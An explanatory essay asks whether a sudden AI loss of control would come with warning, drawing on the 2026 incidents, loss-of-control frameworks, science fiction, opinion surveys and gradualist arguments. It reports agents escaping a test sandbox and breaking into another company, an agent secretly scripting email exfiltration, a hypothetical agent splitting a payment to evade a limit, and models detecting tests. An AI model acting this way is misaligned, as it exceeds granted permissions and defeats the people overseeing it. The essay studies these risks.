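# Would an AI System's Sudden Autonomy Come with Advance Warning?

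## What would count as advance warning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and do many other kinds of intellectual work. Most people first used them as chatbots, typing a question and getting an answer. Companies now also sell agents. The UN's news service describes agents as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for a prompt (*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, Global Issues, 2026). More exactly, an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for typing instructions to a computer).

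An AI agent might one day do serious damage that its developers never intended, and researchers disagree about whether anyone would see it coming. Some think gradual improvement would itself provide warning, some expect no clear warning, and others think warning would come only if governments and companies set out to look for it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "warning" and "autonomy" to mean different things.

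Most of what anyone learns about an agent before its release comes from evaluations, in which researchers give the system a task and record whether it succeeded and what it did along the way. An evaluation can measure capability, meaning what a system can do, or propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Testers can learn about an agent's capability by instructing it to break into a server, and about its propensity by leaving the server unlocked and asking the agent for something else.

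Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment kept separate from real systems and, as The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* puts it, "designed to be isolated from the internet". This isolation can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Ability, permission and overstepping

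"Sudden autonomy" can refer to three different events, which can happen months apart and be caused by different people. Suppose an accounts department wants an AI agent to pay its bills. The version sold in January can't use the bank's payment page without mistakes, but the version released in May can, so the system has gained an ability. In September, the manager grants the agent freedom to act by giving it a login and permission to pay any bill of up to £500. In October, the agent pays a £5,000 bill in ten payments of £500. Nobody allowed this, so it is an unauthorised act, meaning an action by an AI system outside the limits its developer or user set.

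Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction. The manager granted the agent some in September, and in October it took more than she had granted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that more than a hundred experts helped write, makes a similar distinction on a larger scale. In "passive" loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. In "active" loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

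The distinction matters for warning because the three events move at different speeds. Ability comes from training, and evaluators can in principle track it from one release to the next. Permission can change in a minute, regardless of the trend in ability. What agents are in a position to do can therefore change abruptly even while their ability improves smoothly, and someone who tracked only ability would miss the change.

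Overstepping also differs from ordinary error. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, distinguished the two in a September 2026 document that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. The Panel uses "misalignment" for a harder case, in which a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Better planning does not fix misalignment and can make it worse. If the Panel is right, people cannot count on unauthorised acts becoming rarer as systems improve.

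None of the three events requires the system to be conscious. Evaluators establish ability by counting completed tasks, and a grant of freedom can be confirmed by checking passwords and settings. To find that the invoice agent overstepped, the department compares ten payments with one limit. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, makes the same point about the gravest cases, saying that the judgement that control has failed "requires no proof that the machine intended to defy anyone". The system need not be malicious either. An article from United Nations University recalls the story of the robot that overrides humanity in order to protect it, because its objective has lost touch with human judgement and consent. The article adds that today's agents are far from such robots.

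### Signs, shots and alarms

A warning sign is anything observable that should raise one's estimate of the chance of a later serious autonomous act, whether or not anyone notices it. The Hindustan Times reported an example that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After its context (roughly, its working memory) was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent nothing. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was uncertain.

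A warning shot is an actual harmful or alarming act by an AI system that stops short of catastrophe and could prompt a response. The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious candidate. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but without the main escalations. The agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim at full control. The boundary between a warning sign and a warning shot is blurred, and the unused email scripts are a borderline case.

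Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the term "fire alarm" in 2017 for a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once, and he argued that no such signal would come in time for AI. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, gives the example of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The medal would be an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that a system able to win it would soon be capable of general human-level reasoning. People never agreed on this, so when AI systems later reached gold-medal standard on the Olympiad's questions, the result was at most a sign rather than an alarm by this definition. Some people saw ChatGPT's release as a partial fire alarm because public attention to AI and work on its safety both rose afterwards.

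The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies have long used to handle warning signs. It defines an indicator as a behaviour that would in theory signal trouble, and an indication as documented evidence of that behaviour. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and says that all seven have already appeared somewhere in experiments, research or deployed products. Its warning scale runs from level 0, where no indicators appear in any setting, to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

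The scale depends heavily on where a behaviour appears. Level 1 covers behaviour confined to research and controlled tests, while level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm. An agent that begins in a test and ends on another company's servers could fit either level, which is a problem because officials are meant to use the scale to judge how worried to be.

### What the warning would be a warning of

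The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as any situation where people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously, according to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the Hugging Face incident. It had released a Preliminary Report on 1 July.

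The word "reliably" is important there, because people may stop a system once and still lack control of it in this sense. The panel therefore holds that halting the 2026 agents gives no assurance about more capable ones. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, names three conditions that could lead to one: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. These match the invoice agent's overstepping, ability and freedom fairly well, although an environment may also allow an act by accident, through a hole in a sandbox.

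Other definitions vary in strictness. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose wording appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), wrote of humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the panel's version. The 2026 edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is stricter. Its definition, reproduced in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Bengio also chaired that report. The choice of definition affects whether loss of control has already occurred. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening. He has a case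 under the panel's wording, but probably not under the stricter one, because OpenAI regained control of its systems.

The word *serious* also needs a minimum, or every misdirected payment would count as serious. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by severity. Its mildest degree, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold at which US agencies speak of a national-level event. The next degree, bounded loss of control, covers great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Here, an unauthorised act is serious if it reaches at least the bounded degree.

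### From a sign to an action

A warning sign protects people only if someone observes it and people outside the developer hear of it, believe it and act on it, and any of these steps can fail.

Researchers can miss a warning sign even when they are looking for it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that scored existing evaluations for validity, found weak plausibility for loss of control, but it attributes this finding to immature testing and does not treat it as a sign of low risk.

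The first people to see a warning sign usually work for the developer, and they may see it in a model that the company uses or tests but has not released. Outsiders then depend on the company to tell them. Even if one company disclosed everything, gaps would remain, because, as the UN panel notes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

Officials must also believe a warning sign. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency, and found a large gap in how people understood the consequences of losing control of an AI system. Officials who do believe a sign still face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

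### Usable warning

These delays can go into one quantity. Usable warning is the time between the moment when those who can respond know and the moment of the serious act, less the time that the response takes:

W = A − K − R

Here A is the month of the serious act, K is the month in which those who can respond find out, and R is the number of months the response needs to take effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes a sign in month 4 and officials read and believe it at once. The response, say a law and an inspectorate to enforce it, takes 16 months, and the serious act comes in month 14. Then W = A − K − R = 14 − 4 − 16 = −6 months, so the protection arrives six months after the act, even though the sign was public ten months before it.

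Now suppose the developer had seen the sign in month 1 and spent three months deciding to publish. The table shows variations of the case, all with the act in month 14.

| Invented case | K | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication in month 4, new law | 4 | 16 | −6 |
| Publication in month 1, new law | 1 | 16 | −3 |
| Publication in month 4, law drafted beforehand | 4 | 8 | +2 |
| Publication in month 1, law drafted beforehand | 1 | 8 | +5 |
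| Developer acts alone from month 1 | 1 | 2 | +11 |

With these numbers, the slow response comes too late even if the sign is published promptly. The last row shows that usable warning depends on who is responding, since the same sign can leave a company ample time and a parliament none. Real response times vary at least as widely, because passing a law takes much longer than stopping a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to the Eurasia Review piece.

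In practice, nobody knows A beforehand. If the serious act in the first case were equally likely to come at any time between month 14 and month 26, W would lie anywhere from −6 to +6, and the response would have an even chance of being ready. The act might also never come, in which case the response would have downsides and no visible benefit. If a government waits until it is certain of A before responding, W will usually be negative.

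The likely size of W depends on four disputed points. The first is steady growth: whether autonomous ability rises smoothly enough for anyone to estimate A, or whether there will be a discontinuity, a jump far above the earlier trend. Researchers often track this ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The second is whether smaller unauthorised acts come before serious ones and so provide a sign. The third is disclosure, which determines K, the date on which people outside the laboratories learn what those inside have seen. The fourth is response: whether developers, governments and the public would act when the moment came. Some developers have tried to shorten R by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance at which they say they will add safeguards or stop.

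## Stories in which a machine wakes up, and what they lead people to expect

Most people met the idea of an autonomous machine in a novel or a film before they used a chatbot. In one recurring plot, people make a computer or a network bigger or better connected, and one day it turns into a mind with plans of its own. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this the "waking up" trope. Critics say it teaches the public to expect the wrong kind of warning or to dismiss a real one. Few studies have tested that claim, and the stories vary more than critics suggest.

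### How the awakening happens

The plot is short enough to tell as a joke. In the version in Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction*, a team loads a computer with learning software and the sum of human knowledge, then asks it whether there is a god. It replies that there is now. The joke probably goes back to Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers link all the computers in the universe.

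Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in the mid-1960s, opens at 01:50 GMT on 1 December 1975, when every telephone in the world rings. Engineers have just joined the world's telephone networks by satellite. A group of them compare the exchanges to nerve cells and wonder whether the link has taken the network past a critical size. While they discuss what a newborn mind might do, reports of failures come in from everywhere. In a summary that appears in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, the journalist John Markoff described a network that behaves like a baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration.

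In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authority that runs a penal colony on the Moon keeps adding equipment to its master computer, because one large machine is cheaper than several small ones. When its artificial neurons outnumber the neurons in a human brain, it wakes up. Nobody notices except Mannie, a repairman the authority calls in after the computer issues a janitor a pay cheque for trillions of dollars as a joke. Mannie names the computer Mike, and the two become friends and plan a revolution.

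At the start of D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the president of a future North American state gives a computer irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, expecting an unemotional machine to keep the peace better than people do. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. Its designer, Charles Forbin, is surprised by the initiative but agrees. The two computers soon exchange ideas faster than anyone can follow, so the governments cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop the missiles until the governments restore the link.

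The best-known awakening is Skynet's, in the *Terminator* films. A soldier in the first film (1984) says that the American defence network "got smart" and decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia to provoke a counter-attack on the United States.

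These stories combine up to five elements: a threshold of size, a precise moment, consciousness, a will of the machine's own, and hostility. All four machines end up with a will of their own, but the other elements vary.

| Story | Threshold of size | Precise moment | Conscious | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Yes | Yes | Apparently, like an infant | No, it does harm by exploring |
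| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Colossus* | No | No | Yes | Yes, it rules by threat |
| *Terminator 2* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the *Terminator* version has the sudden, conscious and murderous machine that critics usually have in mind, and even there the operators had given Skynet the weapons weeks earlier. Ability, permission and overstepping fall within a single month in that story, though they can be months apart in real systems. Consciousness appears to cause the overstepping, which matches a convention of the genre. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, most writers would agree that a machine must be self-aware to count as an AI, and by that standard none exists. Someone who applied this convention to the invoice agent that split a £5,000 bill into ten payments would see nothing important in what it did.

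### Stories in which the signs come first

Other works put the warning before the catastrophe and focus on how people respond. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), according to Aberystwyth University's notes, philosophers persuade a whole society to destroy its machines because the machines might one day evolve consciousness and supplant humanity. The Erewhonians act on this forecast without waiting for any machine to misbehave, and Butler meant the reader to find them at least partly absurd.

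Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". According to an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the word comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour owed to a landlord, and Čapek knew that such labourers had rebelled in 1848. Early in the play, a manager at the robot factory says that robots occasionally throw down whatever they are holding, stand still and grind their teeth. The managers call this "robot's cramp", treat it as a defect and scrap the affected robots. Helena, a visitor, suspects that it shows a soul. Years later, after governments have bought robots as soldiers, the managers hide the newspapers from her. They take the mail boat's arrival exactly on time as proof that order has held, but the boat is carrying leaflets that call on all robots to kill humanity.

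In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 reports that a part in its spaceship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts bring the part inside, test it and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth also contradicts HAL. They plan to put the part back, see whether it fails, and disconnect HAL if it does not. HAL reads their lips and kills one of them while he is outside with the part. The astronauts had a clear sign and believed it, but their usable warning was negative because their response took longer than HAL needed to forestall it. In Clarke's novel of the same name, the cause of HAL's behavior is a conflict between its instructions to report accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew.

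In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), digital creatures called "digients" learn gradually, much as children do, with no moment of awakening. A company sells them, and their owners spend years teaching them to talk, read and get along with others. The company closes and its software goes out of date. The hardest decisions are about what to let the digients do. One owner must decide whether his may accept a contract that would let a firm copy and alter it. Although the owners know their digients well, they cannot agree on when one is ready to decide for itself.

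Science fiction contains fairly good accounts of missed warnings. Even *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a pure awakening story, opens with a payroll error that the authorities treat as a malfunction. Audience surveys suggest that people don't remember these parts.

### What researchers have measured

The Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute, ran a joint project on AI narratives. Their report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, drew on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts from AI research, literary studies and other fields. The organisers argued that exaggerated hopes and fears, and too many humanoid machines, can misinform debate and affect regulation and funding. They also asked why Western stories favour aggressive figures like the Terminator while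 Japanese fiction more often shows a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). The workshops produced informed judgements about texts and their likely influence, but did not measure what audiences believed.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of about a thousand people in the UK. They described eight common stories about AI to each respondent, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked how excited or concerned each one made them. The fearful stories included people losing their jobs to machines and AI turning against its makers. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern.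 Only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought the term meant robots.

The survey by Cave and colleagues is good evidence that Britons were anxious about AI in the late 2010s and that many pictured it with a body. It does not show that films made them anxious, because it was conducted only once and a person may fear automation for other reasons, such as having seen a machine replace a colleague.

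In a survey for the Royal Society, reported in Rodriguez (2017), *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Britons found AI more frightening in household devices and self-driving cars than in software that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. The Terminator may have contributed to this difference, as may the fact that a car can run someone over. Either way, people who worry mainly about physical machines may miss warning signs from the AI agents that have caused concern in 2026, which have no bodies.

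In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Liang and Lee (2017) analysed a representative survey of 1,541 Americans and found that about 26% reported a heightened level of this fear. People who had seen more science fiction tended to be more afraid, as did people who feared loneliness, unemployment or drones. The correlation with science fiction may not mean that it causes the fear, since fearful people may choose frightening films, or a general tendency to worry may explain both.

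The best attempt to separate these possibilities is Young and Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on American attitudes to autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was strongest among the most attentive viewers. This is again a correlation. In the experimental part, Young and Carpenter reminded some respondents of science fiction before asking for their opinion, and found little sign that the reminder increased opposition. Years of films might still shape attitudes in a way that a single sentence in a questionnaire cannot, but the result counts against the claim that a *Terminator* reference in a speech or a headline changes minds.

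### Do people wait for a dramatic moment?

The claim that matters most to the question of advance warning is that people who grew up with stories like Skynet's will wait for a sudden awakening and ignore the mundane signs that come before it. None of these surveys tests this claim. To test it, researchers would need to show people a series of mundane incidents, such as an agent exceeding its permissions a little more each time, and compare how seriously people with different expectations took them.

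The nearest evidence suggests that dramatic stories about AI do not draw attention away from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) presents three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present-day harm, or a benefit. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, and participants worried much more about the immediate harms throughout. However, the experiments dealt with harms such as bias and misinformation, which people recognise as harms when they see them. An agent that copies a file it should have left alone is easier to overlook, because the act does no damage by itself.

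People also learn about AI by using it. The UK government's survey *Public attitudes to data and AI* found in its third wave that a third of the public were using chatbots at least once a month and that self-reported understanding of AI had risen across society. Over the same period, a growing share expected AI to have a net negative effect, and respondents commonly described their feelings with words such as "scary", "worry" and "unsure". If fiction were the main source of fear, familiarity with actual chatbots should have reduced it, but at least in this survey it did not.

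### Do people dismiss real signs as science fiction?

Critics can dismiss a warning about AI by saying it comes from the *Terminator* films. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both complained of Hollywood's influence in this way, and their reasons are part of the case that AI will improve gradually. This may embarrass the person giving the warning, but there is little evidence that it persuades the public. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, reminding people of fiction did not noticeably weaken their opposition to autonomous weapons.

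The public also seems to take strange possibilities more seriously than the criticism implies. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs a nationally representative survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. In 2023, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. These figures don't show whether fiction shaped people's opinions, and answering a survey commits respondents to nothing. Still, people who thought such AI was only fiction would probably not want to ban it.

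When people do dismiss a real sign, they usually have a more specific reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, list some of these reasons in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People can say that AI systems have tried to escape in only a small fraction of trials, that the laboratory scenarios were contrived, and that the systems may have been only playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as a pattern of excuses, but each is also a fair question that a good evaluator would ask about a particular experiment. Officials who cannot judge the experiment have difficulty telling the excuse from the question, and this delays their belief in a sign far more than any film does.

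### Do people see awakenings that are not there?

In 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine started testing LaMDA, the company's conversational AI system, for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was a person. In one of the conversations he later published, LaMDA generated text describing a very deep fear of being turned off. Google's managers looked into his claims and rejected them, and the company put him on paid leave. Nitasha Tiku reported the story in *The Washington Post* in June 2022, and Google dismissed Lemoine the following month.

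In an informal test, Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. If a system describes itself as a person or as a program depending on how a user approaches it, its answers are not good evidence for either description. Lemoine had also asked LaMDA leading questions, including one that assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient.

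Lemoine was unusual in risking his job over the belief, but many people hold a similar one. In the 2023 AIMS survey, one in five American adults believed that some existing AI system was sentient. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT and found that about two thirds thought it at least possible that it had conscious experience. More frequent users tended to rate that possibility higher. This is also only a correlation, though it suggests that talking to a fluent machine matters at least as much as having seen films about one. The literary scholar Hipple, in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, found the same tendency in mid-century science fiction, where characters ascribe personality and even divinity to machines that impress them enough.

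Something similar happened on a larger scale after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. The discussion site was meant for AI agents, and humans could supposedly only watch. Within days, accounts were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion based on lobsters and proposing private channels that people could not read. Screenshots spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". "Takeoff" means a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI ability.

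Much of the activity on Moltbook was less autonomous than it seemed. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that nothing prevented a human from posting as one. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human intervention. Agents built on the site's usual software check for new posts at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself posts on a regular schedule, and a person who prompts it makes the timing irregular. Li compared the timing of more than 90,000 posts with their content and the accounts' owners. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human intervention, one with an account whose pattern was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

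Wiz had also found that the site's database was open to outsiders and contained login credentials for the agents, so an intruder could have taken control of them. Some had access to their owners' email and files, and an attacker controlling that many agents could have done serious damage without any of them being conscious. The press covered this finding too, but the apparent awakening attracted attention first. Moltbook best illustrates the fear that people will watch for a mind and miss a fault in the system, although one episode cannot show how common that mistake is.

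### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares think such false alarms do lasting harm, which they name after Lemoine. The first person to raise an alarm about a new AI behaviour tends to be the one most easily alarmed. That person speaks too early, and others correctly reject the claim because the technology of the day cannot support it. When systems later improve enough that the claim might be true, it sounds like the old mistake. Real incidents can lose their news value in the same way. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that slightly more determined escape attempts will not be news and that slightly more competent ones will be an old story, until one succeeds.

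False alarms about other hazards can make people take later warnings less seriously. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a single national service issues tornado warnings, so each false one reduces the same institution's credibility. Alarms about AI come from engineers, companies, campaigners and journalists, whom the public may judge separately.

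The record since 2022 offers only mixed support for the Lemoine effect. The LaMDA affair did not stop prominent people from raising a similar alarm over Moltbook less than four years later. Belief in AI minds rose between the AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, which were taken before and after the affair, although the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes it impossible to isolate the effect of one news story. The public, then, has not become immune to claims that a machine has woken up. The effect may still operate among engineers and officials, who remember the earlier mistakes and whose belief matters more for a response. Nobody appears to have measured this, and one way to start would be to interview officials about how they handled successive incidents.

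A false alarm about consciousness also need not discredit a report of an unauthorised act, provided that people distinguish between them. Nobody could check Lemoine's claim about what LaMDA felt, whereas OpenAI's disclosure about an agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email concerned files that investigators could read.

### How the press framed it

Newspapers can help readers separate fiction from reality or confuse the two. *The Washington Post* headlined Tiku's article "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life", which attributes the belief to Lemoine but uses the language of awakening. Some outlets have used more dramatic language with less basis. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Rise of the Terminator?* above a story about a company's poll, in which 62% of Britons said they believed killer robots would become a reality. The article then moved on to driverless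 cars and household robots.

The headlines about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and about the warnings that followed, use different language from these stories. Common Dreams wrote of an "OpenAI cyberattack" and of guardrails "unraveling". The Straits Times asked whether people were losing control of AI, and the UN's news service led with a call for stronger safeguards. None of these headlines mentions a film or a machine waking up. The sample is small, and some of the outlets were reporting a UN panel's sober conclusions, so it cannot show how the popular press as a whole covered the events.

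The choice of words still affects what readers think should happen next. "Cyberattack" puts the incident in a familiar category with established remedies, such as patching systems and notifying victims. It also suggests a human attacker who wanted something, which can obscure that OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone. "Losing control" describes the problem better but leaves open who had control. Both terms are more useful than "awakening" because readers can ask what the agents did and who could have stopped them without having to decide whether the machine was conscious.

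### Models that have read the stories

Clarke and Heinlein did not foresee that developers would train AI systems on enormous collections of text, including science fiction, essays about it and decades of argument over whether AI will rebel. An AI system that threatens its operators may therefore be reproducing a familiar character from those texts. The University of Cambridge feature *From Homer to HAL* (2019) anticipated the problem by suggesting that more diverse stories could feed back into the language and data on which AI systems depend.

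Experiments have since shown that text about AI can change how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat at tasks but contained no examples of cheating. The models then cheated more or less depending on how the documents described Claude. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied how much of the training text portrayed AI systems as behaving badly or well. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Extra text about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful options more often in test scenarios, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened both effects but did not remove them.

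Both teams used documents written for the purpose, so their results do not show how much novels and films influence a commercial model. The results do make some warning signs harder to interpret. If a model in a test pleads not to be switched off, it may be disposed to resist shutdown, or it may have recognised the scene and supplied the expected line. Evaluators can try to distinguish these by removing the dramatic cues, for instance by presenting the shutdown as a routine log entry and checking whether the model still interferes with it. A model that interferes only when the scene resembles a film is still dangerous if deployed in a similar setting. What a model says while playing HAL is weak evidence of its motives, but if it controlled a real antenna, it could still cut off the crew.

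## The case that gradual improvement would give notice

Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun think Hollywood's story of a machine that suddenly wakes up gets engineering wrong, as well as science. Engineers improve things in stages, so people would live with weaker and clumsier machines for years before anyone could build a dangerous one. Society would therefore get its warning from ordinary progress, without any special effort.

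This position rests on three claims: AI improves gradually, with each system only somewhat better than the one before; people who could respond would see the improvement; and they would have time to respond. One claim can hold without the others. Dry rot spreads gradually but out of sight, while a fire in a frying pan grows in full view but leaves only seconds to respond. In the formula W = A − K − R, gradual growth helps people estimate A, the month of the serious act, and visibility makes K earlier. The third claim means that W will be positive.

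### Lesser machines would come first

Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) describes seven habits that lead people to make bad forecasts. One is to think like a screenwriter, who adds a brilliant robot to a world that otherwise resembles our own. According to Inverse, Brooks took an example from the economist Tim Harford, who noted that the androids in *Blade Runner* are so lifelike that it takes special equipment to identify them, yet the hero calls one from a public payphone.

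Brooks argued that the rest of the world would change along with the machines. Long before engineers built a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of humanity, they would have built less intelligent and less hostile ones, and before those, machines that were merely unpleasant to deal with. People would adjust the machines and their own surroundings along the way. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) paraphrases this as a series of disruptions that gives people a chance to practise coping.

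LeCun made a similar argument in March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He expected researchers first to build systems with the main features of human intelligence but only the ability of a cat or a parrot, and then to improve them. He thought large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, had at best primitive versions of four necessary abilities: understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. He expected that developing each ability and then making them work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

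Brooks and LeCun rely mostly on experience of how technology develops. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offers more of a reason why the last step should be small. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first. Researchers are already trying to make AI as useful as they can, and they have to trade one quality against another, such as generality against speed. He expects the best available compromise to improve gradually.

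The evolution of humans looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, but only humans build cities, so a modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so many easy improvements remained until selection changed. Companies constantly select for usefulness, so they should leave fewer easy improvements that could cause a sudden jump. This is a good answer for abilities that companies are trying to develop, but a weaker one for abilities that emerge as by-products of training for something else, because nobody has been steadily improving them.

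Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In this debate, "takeoff" can mean a slow rise in AI's influence as well as a rapid one.

Gradual progress can also be hard to predict. In an exchange in late 2021, Christiano at first put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The miss was embarrassing for the side that expects fewer surprises, but one result cannot decide between two general theories, and Christiano had said that nobody could easily use a trend line to make such a forecast so far ahead.

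Brooks is himself sceptical about extrapolation. As Boing Boing summarises him, someone in the middle of exponential growth cannot know whether it will continue or is about to level off, as mobile phone storage did once most users had enough. This gives equal reason to distrust predictions that superintelligence is imminent or far away.

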